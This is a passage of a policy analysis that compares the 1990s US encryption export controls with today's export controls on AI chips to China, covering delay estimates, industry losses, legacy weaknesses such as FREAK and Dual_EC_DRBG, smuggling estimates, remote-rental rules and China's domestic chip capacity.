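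A binding limit on AI capability would also cost AI companies more than export rules cost software companies. Microsoft could sell Windows abroad with weak encryption, because encryption was one feature among many. A capability limit would restrict the main thing that OpenAI sells and reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Companies that accept a limit in principle might still fight over where to set it.

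A binding rule could still be easier to accept than a voluntary one. A laboratory that holds back alone loses customers to its rivals, so if it wants to slow down, it has a reason to want them bound too. The encryption controls, by contrast, restricted American sellers but left German and Israeli ones free. Laboratories would be most likely to keep supporting a rule that covered all the leading developers, including the Chinese ones. If an American law bound only American laboratories while Chinese companies kept publishing models a few months behind, the laboratories could argue, as the software industry successfully did, that the rule sent business to foreign competitors. The White House has already accepted a version of this argument for Nvidia's H200 chip.

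## What the encryption controls achieved and what they cost

The United States had abandoned most of its encryption controls by 2000, but they may have achieved something useful before then. People who cite the controls as a warning against limits on AI usually say that they failed.

Export licences could aim at prevention (or denial), delay or the shaping of defaults, and each aim needs its own test.

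In 1996, the National Research Council's committee thought that government policy could "at most delay encryption's spread" and that widespread private use was inevitable, according to a summary that Gillogly (1996) posted to a mailing list.

### Who obtained strong encryption anyway

Determined users did obtain strong encryption, through foreign products and copied programs. The National Research Council also listed several apparently legal ways around the export rules. An American company could sell the source code of a product without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which would add encryption and sell the result from its own country. A foreign company could buy an American company along with its encryption products, and officials generally did not try to get them back. RSA Data Security announced in 1996 that it would fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software,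 which might be stronger than anything the company could easily export.

The committee read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products in Walker's survey and found many unsound designs, as the NSA had expected. One British program accepted a key of a single character. Its manual recommended at least six characters, using only letters and digits and ignoring capitals. There are about 2.2 billion such six-character keys, roughly 1/500 of the number of possible 40-bit keys, which American firms could export. An Israeli product came with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. The committee saw only the sellers' literature, so it probably missed other faults. It did not think stand-alone American products were any better on average.

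Users who knew how to choose and manage keys did not have this problem. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), concludes that the controls did not stop motivated users from acquiring strong encryption, and that these may have been the people the security agencies worried about most.

### How long the controls delayed everyone else

There is better evidence that the controls slowed the spread of encryption among ordinary users. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the controls limited what they could sell abroad. Hardly any foreign company filled the gap with general-purpose software that had encryption built in, and a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found none. Foreign users who wanted strong encryption therefore usually had to install a separate program, which few people would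 do. Officials also pointed out that much of the traffic they intercepted around the world was still unencrypted.

Lack of interest could also explain much of this. Americans could lawfully buy any encryption they liked, and most did not encrypt either. The United States is an imperfect comparison, though, because the controls had also weakened the products sold there. The committee thought the controls and a general neglect of security had both kept use low, but it could not separate their effects.

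The delay is the time between when people adopted strong encryption and when they would have adopted it without the controls. Nobody can observe when they would have adopted it, so any estimate of the delay depends on the method used to approximate that date.

Web browsers give a rough measure of the delay. Netscape was selling a version with 128-bit keys in North America by February 1996, but American companies could not generally sell products of that strength to private buyers abroad until January 2000. That suggests the controls delayed sales abroad by almost four years. The delay in use may have been shorter, since banks and online merchants got an exemption in 1998 and foreigners could get past the checks on American download sites. But the committee thought the controls had also impeded the development of common standards, which would have slowed adoption in ways that sale dates don't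 show.

Private messaging suggests that the controls caused a shorter delay. After January 2000, American export rules no longer stopped companies from offering end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Large email providers still left it out of their standard service, according to *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024), a talk to security researchers by the head of Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Whittaker says that companies did much more to protect users after 2013, when NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about government surveillance. If companies left messages readable for more than a decade after the controls ended, the controls were probably not the main obstacle while they were in force.

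At the other extreme, at least one critic of the agencies credited them with holding back widespread encryption for more than twenty years. That estimate covers the effects of their pressure on researchers and standards bodies as well as export licensing, and it includes many years when few people outside government wanted encryption.

The evidence best fits a delay of a few years in the adoption of strong encryption in ordinary commercial software, but nobody can give that estimate a meaningful margin of error. Vermeer judges that the controls "very likely limited" the global spread of strong encryption, but he relies on the 1996 study, so his judgement does not make the estimate more precise. The value of the delay is also hard to assess because the agencies do not publish what they learned from the messages they could still read.

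The controls were most effective at limiting the encryption that software used by default, but they weakened Americans' software as well as foreigners'. Vermeer considers this a drawback because slower adoption of encryption at home weakened US computer security.

### What the industry said it lost

Trade groups tried to estimate what the controls cost. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey by the National Computer Security Association, the Business Software Alliance spoke for software companies, and the Computer Systems Policy Project made forecasts for computer and software makers.

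| Group | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Revenue "at risk" in 1993 because companies could not sell software with DES or similar ciphers worldwide |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion | Possible loss of sales of encryption products in 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion | Possible loss of sales of the computer systems that go with them in 2000 |

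Only the first figure describes sales that companies believed they had already lost. It is about half a per cent of the $32 billion American packaged software market of 1993, while the Business Software Alliance's figure for the same year is between a fifth and more than a quarter of that market. Revenue at risk is an upper limit on lost sales, because it includes customers who would have bought the product anyway.

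Actual losses were also hard to count. An American company might decline to bid for a foreign contract because it didn't expect to get a licence in time, or it might bid with 40-bit encryption and lose. A foreign customer might never invite American bids, either to avoid the licensing process or because American products cost too much. Customers seldom explained their reasons, and no one collected them systematically.

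The value of each lost sale was also debatable. People bought Lotus Notes, a program for sharing work across an office, to collaborate rather than to encrypt, but the committee thought it could not have competed without encryption.

The Software Publishers Association supplied individual cases, including a company that said it had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES to a foreign firm. Such companies wanted looser rules, so they had reason to give high estimates of their losses. Others kept quiet because they feared the licensing officials. When the Commerce Department asked vendors how the controls had affected them, far fewer replied than it expected.

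The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its lowest figure, a few hundred million dollars a year, was the total value of specialised security products sold. Because that figure measures the whole market rather than the loss, the loss in the mid-1990s could have been even smaller.

The committee worried more about later years. Switching programs is expensive once a company has built its work around one, so customers who chose foreign software in 1996 might have stayed with it for a long time. Lotus found that once about 200 people in a company used Notes, demand grew until the whole company had it. American companies still came to dominate the commercial Internet, so the controls evidently did no crippling damage, though they may have been repealed early enough to prevent it. Vermeer sees some evidence of significant economic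 harm, but he again cites the 1996 study, which did not settle how large the harm was.

### Weak options that outlived the rules

In March 2015, fifteen years after the main relaxation of the controls, researchers announced an attack, FREAK, that could still force many web browsers to use export-grade encryption. It exploited TLS, the protocol that protects connections to "https" addresses, in which a browser and a server first agree on which encryption methods to use. Netscape's engineers had included weak methods in an earlier version of the protocol so that American servers could also connect to export-grade browsers.

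One of those methods used RSA, a public-key system, with keys of at most 512 bits. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can work out the private key. Because there are much faster ways to do this than trying every possible key, an RSA key must be far longer than a DES key to give the same protection. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, describes how FREAK worked:

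1. The browser asks the server for ordinary RSA.
2. An attacker who controls the connection between them changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key and signs it as genuine.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key even though it never asked for one.
5. The attacker finds the two primes, recovers the private key and can then read or alter everything that passes.

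Finding the primes took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing. That is too slow to attack a live connection, but Apache, a widely used server program, normally made one export-grade key when it started and reused it until the next restart. An attacker who broke that key once could then attack every later visitor with a vulnerable browser. The researchers demonstrated this on the NSA's public website, which an outside company hosted.

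Two months later, researchers published Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange. This method lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, using a large prime number that need not be secret. The export rules had limited the prime to 512 bits. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that two primes served 92 per cent of the popular sites that accepted the export version. After a week of calculation on each prime, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Unlike FREAK, which needed a faulty browser, Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol. The server signed its prime but not its choice of method, so a browser could mistake an export-grade reply for an ordinary one.

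In 2016 a third attack, DROWN, exploited an obsolete protocol whose export version kept only 40 bits of the key secret. The table shows how many servers accepted the weak options or could be attacked through them.

| Attack and date of scan | Popular sites using HTTPS | Servers with certificates that browsers trust | All HTTPS servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
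| Logjam, March 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% or 4.9% (the paper gives both) | Not given |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 25% | 22% | 33% |

These figures are shares of servers and don't measure how many people had their messages read. The researchers who found DROWN had no reason to believe that anyone had used it before they announced it. Daily scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that the share of servers with trusted certificates that were open to FREAK fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent within a week, partly because a few companies that host many websites changed their settings. Threatpost later reported that about 1 per cent of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

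Programmers and website operators share the blame, since they could have removed the weak options at any time after 2000. They had no pressing reason to, because modern browsers were not supposed to use those options. But each old option gave attackers one more thing to exploit when another part of the system failed.

### Police radios

Weak encryption can last even longer when only a few people are allowed to examine it. TETRA, a radio standard from the 1990s, is used by most of the world's police forces, according to Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published the standard but showed its ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement.

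In July 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue disclosed that it had reconstructed the ciphers from a commercial radio. One of them, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key but reduces it internally to 32 bits. Midnight Blue says that ordinary consumer hardware can search the remaining keys in minutes. The website Crypto Museum reports that one of TEA1's developers said the reduction was mandatory for export approval.

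ETSI denied that this was a backdoor. It said the standards had to comply with export controls, which determined the strength of the encryption, and that 32 bits was appropriate in the late 1990s. The second claim is weak, because there are only 4.3 billion 32-bit keys, 256 times fewer than in the 40-bit products that American firms were exporting. At the speed of the French search that broke a 40-bit key in 1995, trying every 32-bit key would take about an hour and a half. To answer ETSI's claim, Midnight Blue also ran its attack on a laptop from 1998, according to Crypto Museum.

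Schneier, in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, replied that ETSI had described "the very definition of a backdoor". *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* calls the label debatable, since anyone who reads the algorithm can see the weakness. But it points out that openly using a 32-bit key would have met the export rules without misleading anyone. Buyers of export-grade browsers could find out that they had 40-bit encryption, but a police force using TEA1 had reason to think its key had 80 bits.

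A website operator can usually remove a weak encryption option by changing a setting, but replacing a police force's radios takes much longer. A flawed control built into AI chips would also be slow to replace, even if the government that asked for it changed its mind.

### Hidden weaknesses and codebreaking

The 1996 committee advised the government to help its agencies develop new technical ways to investigate as encryption spread. The agencies did that, and some also worked in secret to keep encryption weak. Whittaker dates an NSA programme called BULLRUN to 2000, just after the controls ended. Its staff sought access to data held by technology companies and, where they could not get it, looked for other ways to undermine encryption. Britain's signals intelligence agency had a similar programme called EDGEHILL.

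The best-known case of suspected sabotage concerns Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST included in a standard in 2006. Encryption programs make their keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The method used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, which the standard called *P* and *Q*. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two researchers at Microsoft, showed in 2007 why it mattered who had chosen them:

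- The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It publishes most of the digits of *sQ* as its random output and uses *sP* to make its next secret number.
- Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*.
- That person can take an output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and multiply each candidate for *sQ* by *d*. One of the results is *sP*.
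- From then on, the person can predict everything the generator will produce.

Someone who did not know *d* could not do any of this. If the NSA kept *d*, it had in effect built key escrow without telling the users. Nobody has proved publicly that the NSA kept *d*, but NIST withdrew its support for the method after the Snowden documents pointed to the agency's role. Whittaker repeats the allegation that the NSA paid RSA, formerly RSA Data Security, $10 million to put a vulnerability into software it sold. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

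Agencies could also exploit weaknesses that nobody had planted. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state had the resources to do the preliminary calculation for a 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime, a size many systems still used in 2015. Because so many systems shared the same primes, breaking one would let an eavesdropper read connections to 18 per cent of popular HTTPS sites, and breaking a second would expose 66 per cent of private networks of a common type. They found that leaked descriptions of NSA attacks on such networks were consistent with such a break, though this is weaker evidence than a document confirming it.

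Police often get around encryption by breaking into the device, where messages are readable before encryption and after decryption. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help it unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case a month later, after an outside party found another way into the phone. Police can use methods like this on one device at a time without a master key, but the methods depend on flaws that police have a reason not to report to the manufacturer.

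### Orders to companies

The simplest way to obtain a message is to ask a company that can read it. Whittaker cites a Nebraska woman who went to prison in a case over her daughter's abortion, partly because of unencrypted Facebook messages that Meta gave the police. End-to-end encryption removes that option, so governments have pressured the companies that offer it. In February 2024 a Nevada court rejected a request for a temporary order to stop Meta offering encrypted messaging to minors, though the case continued.

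In January 2025, the British government reportedly issued a secret order requiring Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups anywhere in the world. Apple instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users in February and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October, British newspapers were reporting a second order, limited to British users. The government thus had some success at home, where users lost the strongest encryption, but it was not publicly known to have obtained the access it wanted, and people elsewhere could still use the feature.

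In the European Union, the main dispute is over a law against child sexual abuse material that the Commission proposed in 2022. The original version could have required companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. The European Parliament's 2023 position excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, and in November 2025 the member governments agreed on a text without compulsory scanning. Negotiations on a final law continued into 2026. The Commission also planned to publish a technology roadmap in 2026 on how police might lawfully access encrypted data.

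Vermeer recalls that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, rejected an American request to change its protocols to ease lawful access, partly because the changes would harm network security. He also blames the long dispute over encryption for a lasting loss of trust in the government, especially the NSA. The industry's cost estimates don't include this loss of trust, but it affects any agency that later needs engineers to cooperate.

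### Who won

The end of the controls is usually described as a victory for privacy campaigners and the software industry over the security agencies. Whittaker accepts that it was a real victory, but she argues that its legacy was "to trade privacy for encryption". Online shopping needed strong encryption, she says, so the Clinton administration had a commercial reason to allow it. In 1997 the administration published a plan for electronic commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and put no limits on how companies could track people. Companies then encrypted payments but kept their customers' messages and records of their habits readable, because they made money from that data. Governments could obtain it from the companies, often in secret.

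She also suggests that the security agencies gave up the controls because they expected this arrangement, though she says she has no hard proof. The timing fits her explanation, but it also fits the one officials gave in 1999, that the Defense Department needed strong encryption for its own networks.

Daniel Bernstein, whose lawsuit Whittaker had called a "performance-art-cum-lawsuit", questioned her claim about mass surveillance in a blog post in October 2024. Even strong encryption doesn't stop a company from tracking its customers, because the company is at one end of the conversation and receives their data in readable form. Keeping the 40-bit limit would therefore not have stopped an advertising company from building profiles, and it would have let eavesdroppers read the data too. Whittaker herself thinks a world with a weakened government standard would have been worse. Her criticism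 is more persuasive about what the campaigners left undone than about what caused the tracking.

The security agencies can claim that they were right to warn in the 1990s about criminals using encryption, but they misjudged the timing. According to Whittaker, police and intelligence agencies kept a great deal of access through private companies until 2013, and began to lose it when those companies encrypted phones and messages by default.

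## Chips as a chokepoint

People who reject the comparison between encryption and AI usually point to hardware. Strong encryption ran on any computer, so officials could withhold only the software, which anyone could copy. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which cannot be downloaded and which customs officers can count. Only a few companies can carry out the hardest stages of making them. These stages are chokepoints because a government that controls the suppliers controls who gets the chips.

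Since October 2022, the United States has tested chips as a chokepoint by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers, cloud companies and Chinese manufacturers have had four years to respond.

### Physical assets in RAND's comparison

In his 2024 report for RAND, Vermeer compared encryption with three other technologies that governments had tried to control.

| | Nuclear technology | The Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
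|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that a government can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only encryption has a "no" in the last row. The rating is crude, because encryption ran on physical machines and the Clipper chip was an attempt to tie it to a particular one. But most people could encrypt with computers they already owned.

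Nuclear technology is the most encouraging precedent for chip controls. Vermeer notes that dozens of countries could have built or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten did. The United States tried to keep the science secret but failed, because leaks could not be undone and other countries could repeat the research. Non-proliferation efforts therefore focused on things inspectors could monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Chips resemble fissile material because they can be monitored, whereas training methods, like nuclear science, are hard to keep secret.

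Vermeer left AI out of the table because he thinks the answer depends on how the technology develops. He thinks parts of the nuclear model may suit AI if dangerous systems need great resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor. He warns that if developers can eventually create dangerous models easily on general-purpose hardware, governments may not be able to control it, and aggressive controls could bring national security into conflict with the economy, as they did with encryption. The boundary between the two kinds of hardware is not sharp, because the graphics card in a gaming computer does the same kind of calculation as a data-centre chip, only more slowly and with much less memory.

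### From design to data centre

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone can train a model on it:

1. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits. Google designs its own chips, which Broadcom supplies. Broadcom shipped chips with the power of about two million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a rule that covered only Nvidia would miss a large part of the supply.
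2. A factory, or foundry, builds the circuits on discs of silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips.
3. To do this, the foundry needs lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells machines that use it.
4. The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it.
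5. Another plant packages the processor and memory together. A server maker then builds the packages into computers and sells them to data centres.

| Stage | Main suppliers | How governments limit China's access | How buyers get round the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom | Licences for finished chips | Smuggling, renting chips abroad |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Foundries must check whose design they are making | Front companies |
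| Lithography | ASML | Dutch and American export rules | Older machines, which can make finer patterns with repeated passes |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Licences since December 2024 | Stockpiles, smuggling, Chinese memory makers |

TSMC, ASML and the two South Korean memory makers are based outside the United States. The United States applies its export controls to them through the foreign direct product rule, under which a chip made abroad needs an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or equipment, as nearly every advanced factory does. The encryption controls had no equivalent, because a programmer in Munich could write a DES program without buying anything from an American company.

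Controlling chips at the foundry depends on knowing who the customer is. In 2024 investigators found TSMC silicon in a processor from Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. The order had come through another Chinese design company. American rules now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip until somebody shows otherwise. A November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

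ASML's machines are the easiest item in the chain to control because they fill a large room, cost well over $100 million each and need the maker's engineers to keep them running. But withholding them works slowly, since it limits the factories a country can build in future and doesn't affect chips already in data centres. Refusing an export licence for finished chips takes effect immediately, but the chips are easier to smuggle because they fit in a suitcase.

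### How many chips reached China illegally

Smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's, or roughly what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the time.

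Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. For the export side, it listed a dozen cases of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted weak allegations and scaled the total up for undetected smuggling. In a rough version of this calculation, counting three quarters of the largest case and half of the second largest, since not all of those chips may have reached China, leaves about 190,000. Multiplying by 0.8, because some of the reports are probably wrong, and dividing by 0.25, because Epoch AI guesses that a quarter of smuggling is detected, gives about 600,000. This is close to the 530,000 that its full simulation gives for this method.

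The result depends largely on the guessed detection rate. Epoch AI based its guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed a range of 10 to 80 per cent. In the rough calculation, a rate of 10 per cent would give 1.5 million chips and a rate of 80 per cent would give 190,000.

Epoch AI estimated the Chinese side by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Journalists had found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, and the assumed sales per dealer ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips, which gave a median of about 700,000. The method came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. CNAS (2025) also reports finding 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst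 at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The three estimates in the table therefore share some assumptions, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
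| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

In customs records, China reported $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the largest criminal case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The difference is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

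Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling added roughly 50% to the computing power that China bought legally or made. Despite this large-scale evasion, the export controls did constrain supply. Chinese buyers paid dealers well above the list price for chips, which they would not have done if they could have bought them freely. Export controls on encryption in the 1990s did not create a similar premium for PGP.

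### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The largest criminal case concerns the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 American prosecutors accused people who worked there of sending $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to a front company. They say the front company had nowhere to store or use so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment traces $510 million of servers that went to China in April and May 2025. Other cases are far smaller, such as one over 1,776 H100s and another over 400 chips of an older type.

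Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same pattern in four federal cases since 2025, in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Dennis adds that the budget of the agency policing the trade is a small fraction of that amount.

Counting chips revealed a large gap at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Jensen Huang told senators he had not believed the company was sending chips to China. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China, as PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed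 diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) names him as Shuwei Shao. The charge is still unproven, like most of those in Epoch AI's list.

Investigators could ask where 50,000 missing processors had gone. No one could count missing encryption software in the same way, because sending a copy abroad left the original where it was. But the servers in the Super Micro case could have spent ten months training models before prosecutors filed charges. That delay is tolerable if the aim is to make smuggling risky, but far too long for an authority trying to stop a particular training run, which might take only two or three months.

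Tighter rules also make smuggling more profitable. Dealers sold over $1 billion of smuggled chips in China between April 2025, when the US restricted the H20, and July, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites.

### Renting instead of smuggling

Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips without smuggling them by renting time on chips in Malaysia or elsewhere over the Internet, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that around 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips were sold between 2022 and 2025, and that about 9 million were available to rent. Chinese customers can have used only part of that rental capacity, but it was nearly 14 times the estimated smuggled stock.

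Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips outright through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reported that the Trump administration's decision in May 2025 not to enforce its predecessor's worldwide chip rule had left it unclear whether such sales needed a licence. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales had needed one since 2023.

On 19 November 2026 the bureau brought in a rule meant to stop companies using remote computing to get around limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026). The rule covers the supply of chips and does not treat renting computing power as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those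 places.

Access becomes "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies the number of operations a chip does each second by the size of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster. Computing power in linked data centres counts together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a large job among neighbouring sites. The rule also applies if an operator changes its customers after the sale. Operators already providing such access had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also need a licence because of the risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American-owned.

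A customer can still hide behind a front company that appears to have no Chinese owner. Data centre operators must therefore find out who is really renting, and they lose business when they find a customer they must refuse. Software vendors had a similar conflict of interest when export licences made them responsible for enforcing a ban on resale. But an operator can cut off a customer at once, even during a training run, and the customer has no chips to take away. This gives the government more power over rented chips than over smuggled ones.

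### What China can make for itself

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that four buildings could supply their computers with 286 megawatts. They excluded buildings with few cooling towers, because AI servers produce a lot of heat. Then they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to guess which chips each building held. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blur from turning fans suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

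The estimate is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The photographs show cooling equipment, not chips, so the estimate would be wrong if Huawei had left the racks half empty or filled them with something else.

Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, but at a third of full speed it could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Biden administration's rule on model weights, in about six weeks. Its chips made up only about 11 per cent of Huawei's total sales of the Ascend 910C, the company's main AI chip at the time. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, plans a site with at least 160,000 of a newer Huawei chip.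 The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total production of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the export controls, describes a wider gap. It says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. The two figures may cover different years, but by either estimate China is far short of replacing the chips it cannot buy.

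High-bandwidth memory is the main reason Huawei is expected to trail Nvidia in computing output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. On those figures, Huawei's own memory supply would support about one ninety-ninth of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have 11 times as much memory but still reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Several chokepoints together are therefore much stronger than any one of them, since a country that solves its memory problem still has less efficient chips.

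Beijing has also limited the supply. The United States licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China early in 2026, but Tom's Hardware later reported that Nvidia had not shipped any. American rules allowed Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Some of China's shortage thus results from Beijing's own policy, which makes the effect of American controls harder to measure.

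### What Chinese laboratories say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders also played down talk of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

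Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if the rule on renting cuts off its access to foreign data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

These companies have reasons to exaggerate the effect of chip controls. A laboratory that trails its rivals would rather blame an embargo than its own research, and complaints about chips may win subsidies at home or looser rules in Washington. American software companies had similar reasons to exaggerate their losses in the 1990s. But DeepSeek's admission that its model was worse in a particular way is unlikely to impress customers, and it fits the outside estimates of China's capacity.

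Chinese laboratories have nevertheless kept their best open-weight models within a few months of the best closed ones, through more efficient training methods and, if American companies are right, distillation. Having less computing power seems to have limited how many experiments they could run and customers they could serve, and to have delayed their releases.

### CoCom's machine tools and computers

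The controls on AI chips have a Cold War predecessor in CoCom, whose lists covered encryption, computers and machine tools. Unlike encryption software, computers and machine tools could not be copied over a telephone line.

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Leningrad shipyard eight computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ships' propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the controllers. The paperwork described the machines as simpler ones that CoCom allowed. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, and the sale became a public scandal in 1987. American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines that were harder to track. The damage is uncertain because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, but the machines could not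 be recovered by penalizing the companies later.

Computers followed a similar course. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and Soviet bloc factories were making copies by the early 1970s. Soviet agents also bought Western machines through intermediaries. In November 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a VAX, a powerful American computer, that a smuggler had shipped through South Africa. Today's chip smugglers use the same method. A respectable buyer in a third country orders the chips, which are then shipped elsewhere.

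Soviet computing stayed years behind the West's until the Soviet Union collapsed. Export controls were part of the reason, but the Soviet economy was also bad at turning research into working products, and nobody can say how far it would have lagged with free access to Western machines. Historians will have similar trouble separating the effect of the AI chip controls from that of Beijing's own import restrictions.

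Computers became harder for CoCom to control as they became cheaper. In July 1989 the United States lifted controls on the IBM AT, a common office computer, and its many imitators after the Commerce Department found that Soviet-bloc buyers could get them elsewhere. The controls were based on performance, and widely sold machines had reached the restricted level. This was an early example of the problem Vermeer warns about with general-purpose hardware.

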